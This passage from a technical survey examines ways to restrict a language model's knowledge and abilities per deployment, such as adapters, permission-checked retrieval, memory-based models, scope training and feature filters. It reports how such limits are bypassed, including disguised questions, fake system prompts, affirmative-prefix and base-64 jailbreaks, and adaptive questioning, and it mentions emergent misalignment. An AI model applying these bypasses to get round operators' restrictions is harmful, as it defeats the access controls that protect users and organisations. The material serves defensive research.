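| Adapter with a switch, denied | 57.0% | 54.7% |

The two approaches were about equally useful on unfamiliar tasks. The private experts did six points better on familiar tasks, but that difference was measured on 100 examples. They didn't help on a third test of 160 tasks with complicated constraints, where the model solved 14.4% with them and 15.0% without. In a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they raised the success rate on familiar tasks from 9% to 36%.

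When access was denied, the switch still let parts of the adapter run 1,225 times, about 0.04% as often as when access was allowed. This is a reason to distrust that particular switch, which left the adapter attached to the model and tried to disable it, rather than a reason to prefer private experts, as Huang and Singh conclude. A server can avoid the problem by never attaching the adapter. Still, the finding shows why an operator should count how often restricted parts run. Comparing answers wouldn't have been a reliable check, since on unfamiliar tasks the denied model's text differed from the original model's in 99 of 100 cases even though no private expert had run. Huang and Singh attribute such differences to small numerical effects of processing requests in separate batches.

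As with adapters, denial removes only what the private part added. The denied model still succeeded on more than half of the tasks in the table, and Huang and Singh warn operators not to present denial as proof that a user can't bring out the skill. The guarantee also depends on the server's software and identity checks, because someone who has downloaded the weights, including the private experts, can set the mask however they like.

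### Cutting a sum short

Adapters and private experts control additions to a model. Rauba and colleagues try to limit the computation the base model itself can do, using what they call Nested Least-Privilege Networks.

They replace a table of weights W with a product BA, as LoRA does for its small update, but here the product stands in for the whole table. Multiplying it out gives a sum of terms, each made from one column of B and one row of A. A term like this has rank one, which means that whatever goes in, the output always lies along a single direction. The privilege setting g says how many terms to keep:

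W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where bᵢ is the i-th column of B and aᵢ is the i-th row of A. Raising g adds terms and never takes any away, so a layer can produce every output direction available at a lower setting and possibly more.

A table with two rows and two columns is enough to see what is lost. Let W have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two rank-one terms:

- the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), which gives a table with the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
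- the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1), which gives a table with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

The first term uses only the sum of the two input numbers, and the second uses only their difference. For the input (5, 1), the sum is 6, so the first term gives (12, 12). The difference is 4, so the second term gives (4, −4). Adding the two results gives (16, 8).

| Input | g = 2 | g = 1 | g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
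| (5, 1) | (16, 8) | (12, 12) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 5) | (8, 16) | (12, 12) | (0, 0) |

At g = 1, the layer gives the same output for both inputs, so later layers cannot recover the difference from that output. But in a real model, information also travels around layers by other paths.

Dropping terms from an ordinary trained model ruins it, because it wasn't trained to work without them. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the factors, at each step reducing a weighted combination of the loss at the full setting and the loss at one randomly chosen lower setting. The fine-tuned model gets gradually worse as g falls.

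The running system has three parts. A monitor gathers signals about the request, such as its wording, its risk or the user's role. An allocator turns those signals into a setting g, and an enforcer applies g inside the model. For the pharmacy, the monitor might detect that an anonymous customer is asking about doses, the allocator might choose a low setting, and the enforcer would drop the later terms for that request only. The next request could run at the full setting with the same weights.

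### Five allocators on Pythia-1B

Rauba and colleagues tested allocators on small puzzles, such as checking whether a string of brackets balances or whether one string contains another. They trained the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on these puzzles and allowed ranks from 128 to 2,048. Three of the allocators aimed for a target accuracy, and the figures below are averages over targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

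| Allocator | Brackets: accuracy and average rank | Substrings: accuracy and average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest rank | 99%, 2,048 | 100%, 2,048 |
| Always the lowest rank | 87%, 128 | 76%, 128 |
| One fixed rank, chosen in advance | 91%, 469 | 92%, 597 |
| Start low, go up a step while unsure | 90%, 240 | 89%, 291 |
| Start low, jump to the top if unsure | 90%, 315 | 90%, 859 |

Raising the rank in steps achieved nearly the same accuracy as a fixed setting with about half the average rank. It takes longer because the model has to run again at each step.

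These allocators save computation, but they don't check users' permissions. They use only the prompt and the model's uncertainty, and they give harder questions a higher rank. Someone who asked for a difficult exploit would get the full rank because the request was difficult. Rauba and colleagues' framework allows an allocator to use a person's role, but they don't test this. Such an allocator would also need a way to determine the right setting for each role.

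### A narrower competence or a weaker model?

The puzzle results suggest that lowering the rank across the whole model mainly makes it weaker overall. The model could still solve easy puzzles after a large cut, and it failed on hard ones first. Least privilege instead requires selective abilities, such as a pharmacy model that is excellent at drug interactions and useless at exploits. Rauba and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a particular rank to correspond to a particular ability.

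They got closer to this by lowering the rank in selected places. They replaced the MLP tables in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about a billion tokens of general text. They then cut one table at a time and tested the model on five subjects from MMLU. Most cuts did almost nothing, but a few hurt some subjects much more than others. A search combined up to nine such cuts to maximise

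score = (average accuracy on kept subjects) − 2 · (average accuracy on suppressed subjects) − penalties,

with a heavy penalty whenever a kept subject lost more than one percentage point. It found settings that lowered accuracy on chemistry, or on chemistry and biology together, with little loss in the other subjects.

This is evidence that a cut can be selective, though only in a very small model, which has little chemistry knowledge to lose. The search also selected settings by their scores on multiple-choice tests, so some may disrupt how the model answers chemistry questions while leaving much of its chemistry knowledge intact. The earlier unlearning studies found this problem.

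Rauba and colleagues argue that a lower rank removes the ability itself. To test this, they told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket puzzle and write a poem about the moon instead. At high ranks, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal state, even though it had been told to refuse. At ranks of 64 and below, the classifier did little better than guessing. But the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at those ranks too, so the experiment shows that a very weak model can't solve the puzzle. It doesn't test the selective cuts to chemistry, and a simple classifier can miss knowledge that other methods reveal.

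The paper is also inconsistent about what an attacker could recover. It argues that repeated questions can't bring back a suppressed ability unless the system raises the setting, but its impact statement warns that suppressed abilities "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning". The warning is safer to rely on, because the selective cuts leave most of the network running and Rauba and colleagues report no relearning test. Someone with the complete weights wouldn't need to fine-tune the model, since the file contains every term and they could set g to its maximum. A developer could delete the later terms before releasing a model, but it is unknown how quickly fine-tuning would restore the abilities.

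### Steering by permission

A server can also adjust the model's internal state according to the user's permissions, much as Nullify does for unlearning. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this without training. It computes a steering direction for each class of permission and shifts the internal state along that direction while the model generates its answer. *Permit* (2026) also adjusts the model's internal representations according to permission.

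The argument for steering is that privileged knowledge and general ability can't be cleanly separated, which makes it impractical to split the weights by privilege. This argument is reasonable for subjects the model learned in ordinary pretraining, but weaker for a hospital's private records, which the hospital can train into an adapter from the start.

Steering falls between the two kinds of switch. The server decides whether to apply it, so a user can't turn it off with a prompt. But the model still computes with the restricted knowledge, and whether steering keeps that knowledge out of the answer depends on the prompt. An operator can prove that an adapter was absent by checking what the server loaded. To check steering, the operator has to test many prompts, and a user may still find one for which the steering is too weak.

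## Keeping knowledge in a store that is checked at retrieval

If a hospital keeps patients' records in a database, ordinary code can check a user's permission before the model sees a record, and nothing the user types can change the result. Of the ways to scope a model's knowledge, this is the most like a file permission, because each piece of knowledge has an entry to which access can be granted or refused. The check doesn't cover what the model learned in training, and most companies attach a store of documents to an ordinary model, which knows a great deal without it. A few research models learn during pretraining to look facts up instead of memorising them, so far more of what they can say comes from the store.

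### Checking permission before the model reads

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual way to connect a model to a company's documents. Software searches the collection for passages that match the question and puts the best ones in the prompt. The ranking depends only on how well a passage matches, so a finance officer's question about the cost of cardiac care may bring up a patient's file. A secure search needs a second condition. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define the documents it may return as

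{ d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit },

where q is the question, u the user, d a document in the collection D, θ a cut-off and P the access policy.

They tested this at the software company Red Hat with 300 invented documents belonging to three departments. Without the second condition, 98% to 100% of questions aimed at another department's documents retrieved at least one of them, compared with none when the condition was applied. Another 90 prompts used tricks such as telling the system to ignore its rules, and these also retrieved nothing forbidden. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while a hosted model took three to seven seconds to answer. The check has to run on the server because a user who controls the program that calls the search could call an unchecked version.

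The timing of the check matters too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements. Separate collections for each group isolate data best, but nobody can search across them. Access labels on each passage let the search skip forbidden ones, but a change of policy may mean rewriting many labels. Searching everything and discarding forbidden passages afterwards is the easiest arrangement but also the weakest, because those passages have already left the store and only one filter keeps them from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a study by Namboothiri in which this last arrangement exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of queries.

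Late filtering can also lose good answers, because forbidden passages may fill the top results and leave nothing after the filter removes them. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the top five results included every relevant passage in a collection of 100, but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000. The share was inversely proportional to the collection's size, which looks like an artifact of the synthetic test. A real collection might lose much less.

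Checking permissions inside the database avoids both problems. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, stored documents and their permissions in one database instead of separate systems. On 50,000 documents, this eliminated leaks between customers and made searches limited to one customer 74% faster. The original leak was small, at 0.2% of 1,000 queries according to Liu and colleagues.

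### Rules, labels and the model's own judgement

Some systems use a language model to control who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) uses one to filter questions and answers according to the user's role. Liu and colleagues report that it scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that counts both missed violations and false alarms, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. The fixed filter is also easier to audit.

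Leaving the decision to the model that writes the answer is riskier still. *MemArena* (2026) tested personal assistants on questions from people who shouldn't receive the owner's protected facts, without giving the assistants a rule for each fact. The assistants revealed the fact in 23% of 5,475 attempts, and when they didn't, it was generally because they lacked it. In the one system whose searches the researchers could trace, the top ten results omitted the conversation containing the fact for 76.7% of the questions, so a better search engine would have made that assistant less safe.

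Letting the model read a restricted document and then censoring its answer doesn't work well either. Liu and colleagues built a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. The filter completely stopped the model from copying long passages, but the model could still reveal facts in different words. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from an 8-billion-parameter model.

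A fixed rule works reliably only if its labels are accurate. Liu and colleagues cite work in which one kind of retrieval system became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of its labels were wrong. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee likewise depends on every document having the right owner and the login system identifying every user correctly.

### Refusing a document whose contents the model knows

Suppose the pharmacy's supplier puts its virology papers in a restricted collection. A customer without permission can't retrieve them, but can still ask the model about virology, because its pretraining data included plenty of it. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge this limitation. Their system controls what enters the prompt, but the model may still produce anything it absorbed in training.

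Tests of permission checks rarely expose this gap. Arceo and Narsing used invented documents, which the model could not have learned beforehand, and counted forbidden passages retrieved, not forbidden facts in the answer. Only 21 of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed mainly measured whether protected content reached the user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Like adapters, permission checks at retrieval suit private records but do almost nothing to withhold a subject that is widely covered on the public web.

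### Training a model to look facts up

A model that never memorised the facts would close that gap. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University tried to build one in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). The design was later renamed Limited Memory Language Models, or LMLMs.

They began by marking facts in the training text. GPT-4o annotated a small set of passages with facts in the form (entity, relation) → value. A second model flagged the 10% of lookups that were hardest to predict from the preceding text, and the team discarded these. A third, with 8 billion parameters, learned from the cleaned examples and annotated all of the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The annotations also became the database, which has 54.6 million entries. A training sentence then looks roughly like this:

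Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The model trains on this text in the ordinary way, except that the loss skips the values inside the brackets:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | earlier text), summed over every position t outside a returned value.

The loss skips the bracketed date and the mark that closes the bracket, so the model learns to write the query but gets no training signal for producing that date from memory. The second copy of the date does count towards the loss, but by then the model can copy it from the bracket. In an invented example, an ordinary model might give the date a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, and training would adjust its weights to memorise the date. If the date is already in the context, the probability might be 0.99 and the loss 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to learn. A fact that the annotator misses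 has no bracket, so the model can still memorise it.

When the finished model needs a fact, it writes the mark that opens a lookup, followed by the entity and the relation. A program turns this query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the stored entries. If the closest match scores at least 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the program inserts that entry's value into the text. Otherwise it inserts "unknown". The model then continues writing.

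An operator could add a permission check by making the program skip any entry the user may not read. A capability token could then grant access to specific entries, such as those on drug interactions, for the length of one conversation. Zhao and colleagues tested the simpler case of deleting an entry, which denies it to everyone.

### Forgetting ten authors

They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. They taught an existing one-billion-parameter model to use lookups and fine-tuned it on annotated text about the authors. They then deleted the entries for ten authors, or 5% of the data. After the deletion, a statistical test did not distinguish the model from one that had never seen those ten authors (p > 0.05), and the model's general usefulness didn't change. Unlearning with NPO made the model somewhat less useful.

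Deletion clearly takes less work, since it needs no training and no retain set. But passing the statistical test is weak evidence of forgetting, since the models that Gupta and colleagues unlearned with NPO came close to passing it and still leaked facts when prompted. The facts were also about invented authors, whom the model had seen only in annotated text, so the result is little evidence about facts that an ordinary model has already absorbed from thousands of web pages.

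### With the store switched off

A harder test is to disable lookups and see which facts the model can still produce. The table below includes a newer version of the design, *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026). When the model reaches a fact, it produces a marker, and the program searches with the model's internal state at that point instead of a written query. During training, a second term in the loss pulls this state towards the state the model produces for a matching question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and away from the states for other questions.

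An entry can now be any short stretch of text, not just an entity-relation-value triple. Each entry keeps a link to its source document, so an operator could presumably give the entry that document's access label. The largest store had 2.2 billion entries, drawn from Wikipedia and general web pages.

FactScore is the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a factual statement, and TriviaQA and PopQA are sets of factual questions. The ordinary models are the same size and were trained on the same text, but without lookups.

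| Model | Test | Ordinary model | With lookups | Lookups disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters | FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
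| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters | PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

Both teams emphasise the large drop between the last two columns, which shows that the models rely on the store. Comparison with the ordinary model is a better measure of how much knowledge is missing from the weights, and those results are mixed. With lookups disabled, the models kept about 74% and 66% of the ordinary model's score on T-REx. The newer model kept more than 90% on PopQA and half on TriviaQA, and it did better than the ordinary model on FactScore.

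Some of the remaining score is probably guesswork, because a model can often complete "is an Indian" with "actor" without knowing the person. Ordinary models this small also memorise few facts, which leaves little room for a difference. The same comparison at 8 billion parameters would be much more informative. The evidence so far shows that this kind of training moves some factual knowledge out of the weights, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some remains there.

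The store makes small models much more useful, regardless of how much knowledge they still hold themselves. Feldman and colleagues' model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o mini. However, the benchmark is meant to test what a model knows without help, and the small model used the store. Its general language ability was about the same as that of the ordinary models.

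### One deleted fact under three conditions

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, asked where a model's correct answer comes from when the fact has been deleted from its database. They used Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model and tested each fact with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups disabled. To delete a fact, they removed its main entry and every entry that stated it under another name.

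One of their facts is that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. With the full database, the lookup should find this entry:

United States → capital → Washington, D.C.

In the second condition that entry is gone. The closest one left is

Government of United States → seat of government → Washington, D.C.

The program inserts its value, and the model answers "Washington, D.C.", although the deletion was complete by the auditors' definition. In the third condition the lookup returns "unknown", and none of the direct questions put to this database got a correct answer.

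The audit gives each fact f two scores. L(f) is 1 if the model is right with lookups disabled, which suggests that the weights hold the fact. R(f) is 1 if the model is right only with lookups enabled, so the answer must have come through another entry. For the capital, L = 0 and R = 1.

Over 12,228 such tests, L averaged only 0.11%. R depended heavily on how the database was built. Raeesi and Roed used the original database and twelve small ones of their own, in four designs. The last column below divides the second figure by the first to correct for three small databases that barely worked even before deletion, which lowers the averages.

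| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 54.6 million entries | about 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
| One entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Differently worded entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

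The design in the last row was meant to be difficult, and the capital comes from one of its databases, which covers countries. In that database, 23% to 46% of deleted facts came back, depending on the style of the question. The 0.7% is based on only four correct answers out of 600, and it may be too low for other material because real collections also repeat facts in different words.

Recovery was easier because the program used the closest entry even when none reached the similarity threshold of 0.6. Zhao and colleagues' rule was to return "unknown" in that case. A strict threshold would probably have blocked some of the recovered answers but also made more lookups of permitted facts fail.

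A near match can also cause harm by giving a wrong answer. In another database, the closest remaining entry gave the country's largest city, and the model named New York City as the capital. If the pharmacy withheld the maximum dose of one medicine, a lookup that accepts near matches might return the dose of a similar one. The system should therefore refuse clearly when an entry is withheld.

The 0.11% figure should be interpreted more cautiously than it is in the audit. The same model completed 38.5% of T-REx statements without the database, so its weights do hold facts. The two tests cover different facts and also disable the store differently. In the audit, the lookup returned "unknown", and because the model was trained to rely on lookup results, this may have kept it from using what it remembered. In the T-REx test, it could continue writing. The model wasn't fine-tuned in any of these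 experiments to see whether more facts would come back, so its weights may contain suppressed knowledge that prompting doesn't reveal.

### Skills in files

An agent can also load written instructions for a task, such as preparing a financial report, from a file it opens only when needed. Developers call these files skills. An operator can set permissions on these files as easily as on any other document.

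*SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much the files help by running the same tasks with and without them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, summarises a version with 86 tasks in 11 fields and 7,308 runs. Focused files of moderate length raised the success rate by 18.8 percentage points, so withholding a good file can make an agent less likely to succeed. Exhaustive documentation lowered the rate by 2.9 points. Agents didn't get the same benefit from files they wrote themselves before starting a task as from files that people had prepared.

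But that effect is limited to what the file adds. The agents in *SkillsBench* usually found and opened the right file, and many of the remaining failures came when they had to carry out its instructions. The ability to carry them out comes from the model's weights. If a company restricts access to its own procedure for testing a network, a model that already writes exploits well will still write them.

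### What the store can hold and who looks after it

Facts are much easier to move into a database than skills. "Warfarin, interacts with → aspirin" is a natural database entry, but there is no single value to look up for working out why a program crashes or how to turn the crash into an attack. Zhao and colleagues limited their design to facts about particular entities and regard anything broader as an unsolved problem. Feldman and colleagues relaxed the format, but their entries are still short pieces of factual text. Both designs deliberately leave language and reasoning in the weights. An LMLM could give the pharmacy an allow-list of medical facts, but it wouldn't remove a skill such as exploit writing.

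The largest models pretrained this way are also small, with fewer than 400 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest GRAM model. Feldman and colleagues used 90 billion tokens of web text. A developer has to annotate the training data and pretrain from scratch, so they can't apply the method to a finished model. If the developer kept the store private, an outsider would not get the withheld facts from the weights alone, but anyone with the weights could attach their own store.

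Raeesi and Roed conclude that, for a hosted model, the database administrator now determines what the system forgets more than the model does. This helps in one respect because an administrator can inspect entries, log lookups and reverse a mistake in seconds, none of which is possible with billions of weights. But the administrator has to find every entry that reveals the answer, including those that state it in different words. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting everything within a certain similarity of the target. In their example, that would remove the correct and harmless fact about the seat of government. A wide radius around a dangerous virology fact would also remove some of the vaccine developer's knowledge, while a narrow one would leave the answer retrievable.

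## Fine-tuning or shrinking a model for one deployment

Few companies will pretrain a model with removable modules or rebuild one around a database. A pharmacy chain, for example, is much more likely to pay someone to adapt a general model. Vendors use names like "pharmacy model" for quite different products. One vendor teaches the model to decline questions unrelated to pharmacy. Another trains it further on pharmacy text to improve its answers. A third builds a smaller model that is supposed to hold only what the job needs. The pharmacy should find out which product it is buying, because the three can leave very different amounts of virology in the weights.

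### Telling a model to stay on topic

The easiest way to keep an assistant on topic is to write the limit into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of the context. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*, writing prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do and included rules for resisting attempts to change its instructions.

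They then asked each assistant 3,351 factual questions from MMLU, first plainly and then in disguise. Another language model wrote the disguised versions, making each question look like part of that assistant's job without changing the underlying question. For example, the appointment assistant might get a chemistry question as something the clinic has to settle before booking a patient. The table shows English results for six of the 26 models.

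| Model | Questions within scope answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3, 235 billion | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

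These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a buyer couldn't have predicted the differences from the models' general capability. GPT-5 refused plain questions about as reliably as the two models above it but answered more than a third of the disguised ones.

Models also refused less often later in a conversation. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start, but only 53% after it had answered a single disguised question. Lei and colleagues added a reminder to follow the system prompt after every user message. This raised Llama's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, but raised GPT-5's only from 63.4% to 73.4%. It also made the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer.

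A disguise supplies no chemistry. Any correct answer that it brings out was within the model's reach all along.

### Training the refusal into the model

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, asked whether training works better than a prompt. The team, most of them at IBM Research, defined scoping as a function. Let Q be all possible queries, D the relevant ones, R the set of ordinary answers, and ⊥ a refusal. A scoped model f satisfies

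f(q) ∈ R if q is in D, and f(q) = ⊥ if q is in Q but not in D.

The model must also answer relevant queries as well as it did before. This is an allow-list, since the developer specifies D and the model refuses everything else. Ordinary safety training does the opposite, teaching the model to refuse a small set of requests and answer a vast set of others. The definition covers only the model's outputs, so a model that has complete knowledge of virology but always declines to discuss it satisfies the definition as well as a model with no knowledge of virology.

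Yunis and colleagues compared a system prompt with several kinds of training, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 2,048 relevant requests with correct answers and 2,048 irrelevant ones, each paired with "I cannot answer that." In preference training, the model was given both a real answer and a refusal for every request and learned which to prefer. They also trained a probe, a small separate network that uses the main model's internal state to determine whether to allow an answer.

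The last method was circuit breaking, which earlier researchers had developed for dangerous requests. If h is the original model's internal state and h′ the new one, the training minimises

α · ‖h′ − h‖² on relevant requests + β · max(0, cos(h′, h)) on irrelevant ones.

The first term keeps the state where it was. The second pushes it towards a right angle with its old direction, where the cosine is zero. For example, it might turn the state (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The later layers can't process such a state, so the model stops producing coherent text. When the team asked one of these models to write a letter to its younger self, it kept repeating "words words TV". They counted that as a refusal, but a pharmacy would want to replace it with a polite message.

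The table shows two tests on Mistral 7B. In one, the allowed tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarising, and the training included maths and simulated programs as requests to refuse. The other swapped the two groups. "Unseen" requests came from neither group and included biology questions and requests for recipes.

| Method | Language work allowed: wrongly refused | Language work allowed: unseen requests refused | Maths allowed: wrongly refused | Maths allowed: unseen requests refused |
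|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning refused at least 95% of the requests it should have when they were like those in its training data. On unseen requests it refused only 28% in the first test, fewer than the prompt alone. The model had probably learned to refuse maths rather than everything except language work. In other experiments, fine-tuning improved a great deal as the team added more kinds of irrelevant request to the training data, while circuit breaking did relatively better with only a few kinds. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or a probe for most developers, because varied examples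 are easy to collect and circuit breaking is hard to tune. A small change in the number of training steps could greatly change circuit breaking's results.

The unseen column matters most to the pharmacy because training examples can't cover everything a customer might ask. A vendor who tests only on the topics used in training will report a far better figure than the pharmacy will get.

### What got past the training

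In the extended version of their paper, Yunis and colleagues attacked Mistral 7B using methods available to an ordinary user. They pasted in a false system prompt that presented the forbidden task as the permitted one. They asked a permitted question first, to make the model more likely to answer the forbidden one. They added an opening such as "Sure, here's a response to your request:", encoded the request in base-64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), or had a second model rewrite the request repeatedly until a version worked.

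The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning both performed poorly. Circuit breaking, alone or after fine-tuning, did better. So did the probe, but it refused too many legitimate requests. No method came close to stopping everything. Requests encoded in base-64 got past all of them, but the model usually replied with a stock phrase such as "Hello world!" or with invalid code, which told the user nothing. A more capable model that reads base-64 fluently might have given a real answer.

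The team also compared the model's internal states before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed the states only near the end of the prompt, while circuit breaking changed them throughout. This may explain why circuit breaking is harder to evade. It also suggests that a fine-tuned model processes an off-topic request much as it did before training and starts to refuse only just before answering.

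Every method that trained the model used LoRA adapters, so anyone who has the files can leave out the adapter and get the general model back. This isn't a problem on a company's own server, but it means the training suppressed abilities without removing any.

### Filtering the features inside a model

A developer can also try to enforce an allow-list inside the model while it runs. Because unrelated concepts share the same neurons, the developer first needs a way to tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to separate them. It turns the state h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

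h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D.

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the state accurately while using few features at once. Many features match something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

A filter can then keep only the features that the job needs. Suppose a question about an antiviral drug in pregnancy activates three features: dosing at strength 3, pregnancy at 2 and viral replication at 1.5. If the pharmacy's list contains only the first two, the filter rebuilds the state as 3 × dosing + 2 × pregnancy and passes that to the next layer. The filter doesn't change the weights that produced the viral replication feature or those that would have used it.

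Hernandez tested SAE filters as a form of allow-list scoping and found that they made models safer than LoRA fine-tuning or prompting did, though there was room for improvement. The approach is attractive because an attack that relies on overlooked knowledge in the model needs features that aren't on the list.

Earlier work gives reasons for caution. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. Setting the biology features to zero didn't work, so they had to set them to negative values. This result doesn't carry over directly to an allow-list, which switches off nearly all features rather than a few chosen ones, but it does show that a model can retain knowledge of a subject without a feature that seems essential to it.

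An SAE's features may also be too coarse for the limit an operator wants. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) used SAE features to detect off-topic requests. The method records the ten strongest features in each layer of a Gemma 2 model, learns which features usually follow which on relevant text, and flags a request as off-topic if its sequence is unusual. This worked fairly well for broad subjects, but with the 2-billion-parameter model it did badly on requests divided into 150 narrow purposes, because many purposes activated overlapping features. If vaccine work and weapons work activate the same features, a filter that relies on those features has to allow both or block both.

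*CRISP* (2025) is another unlearning method. It trains the model to suppress the chosen features permanently, because someone with access to the weights can bypass or reverse a filter that runs alongside the model.

### More training on the task

When a vendor trains a model further on pharmacy text, the model gets better at pharmacy but doesn't necessarily become narrower, because no term in the loss rewards it for losing virology. It may still lose some other knowledge by accident, and the vendor won't know whether it has, because the training data contains no questions about virology.

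Experiments on narrow fine-tuning usually report how much the model improved at its task, but rarely how its other abilities changed. Delcourt and colleagues measured both in a small test that tried to confine two Llama 3.2 models to science and technology, so they wanted accuracy in other subjects to fall. Prompting mostly failed. Fine-tuning worked better, but lowered that accuracy only modestly. The 1-billion-parameter model had little competence to lose, since it had scored only 33% on science questions beforehand and about the same on the rest, where guessing scores 25%. The 3-billion-parameter model is the more useful test because it started at 48%.

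Training a model on one subject is a poor way to erase its knowledge of another. The evidence for this is limited, but it agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia test, in which unrelated training restored a model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

Narrow training can damage the model's good behaviour, as in the ten-example fine-tuning that Casper cited. *S3LoRA* (2025) looked at models that developers had fine-tuned to plan an agent's steps. In two of its comparisons, attacks succeeded 20% and 25% of the time after ordinary LoRA training. Pruning the riskier layers of the adapter reduced those rates to 6% and 5%, while performance on the task stayed about the same or improved slightly. The comparisons don't include the models before fine-tuning, so they can't show how much the training had reduced safety. But pruning the adapter lowered the attack rates, which suggests that the adapter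 was causing much of the harm.

A stranger side effect is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests included a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice.

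A pharmacy that trains its model on years of unchecked chat logs, including careless advice about doses, has more reason to worry about safety than one that trains on careful answers. In either case, the vendor should repeat the safety tests on the finished model.

### Variants that refuse less

Laboratories also do the opposite, adapting their models to give vetted users more than the public gets, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Security professionals often need help that looks exactly like an attack, so refusals hinder their work. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which OpenAI describes as based on identity and trust, classifiers refuse fewer of a vetted security team's requests to GPT-5.5.

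SecurityBrief UK lists three levels of access. Everyone can use standard GPT-5.5. Vetted defenders get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, is for specialists who have a client's permission to attack its systems as a test. The trusted-access programme still blocks stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

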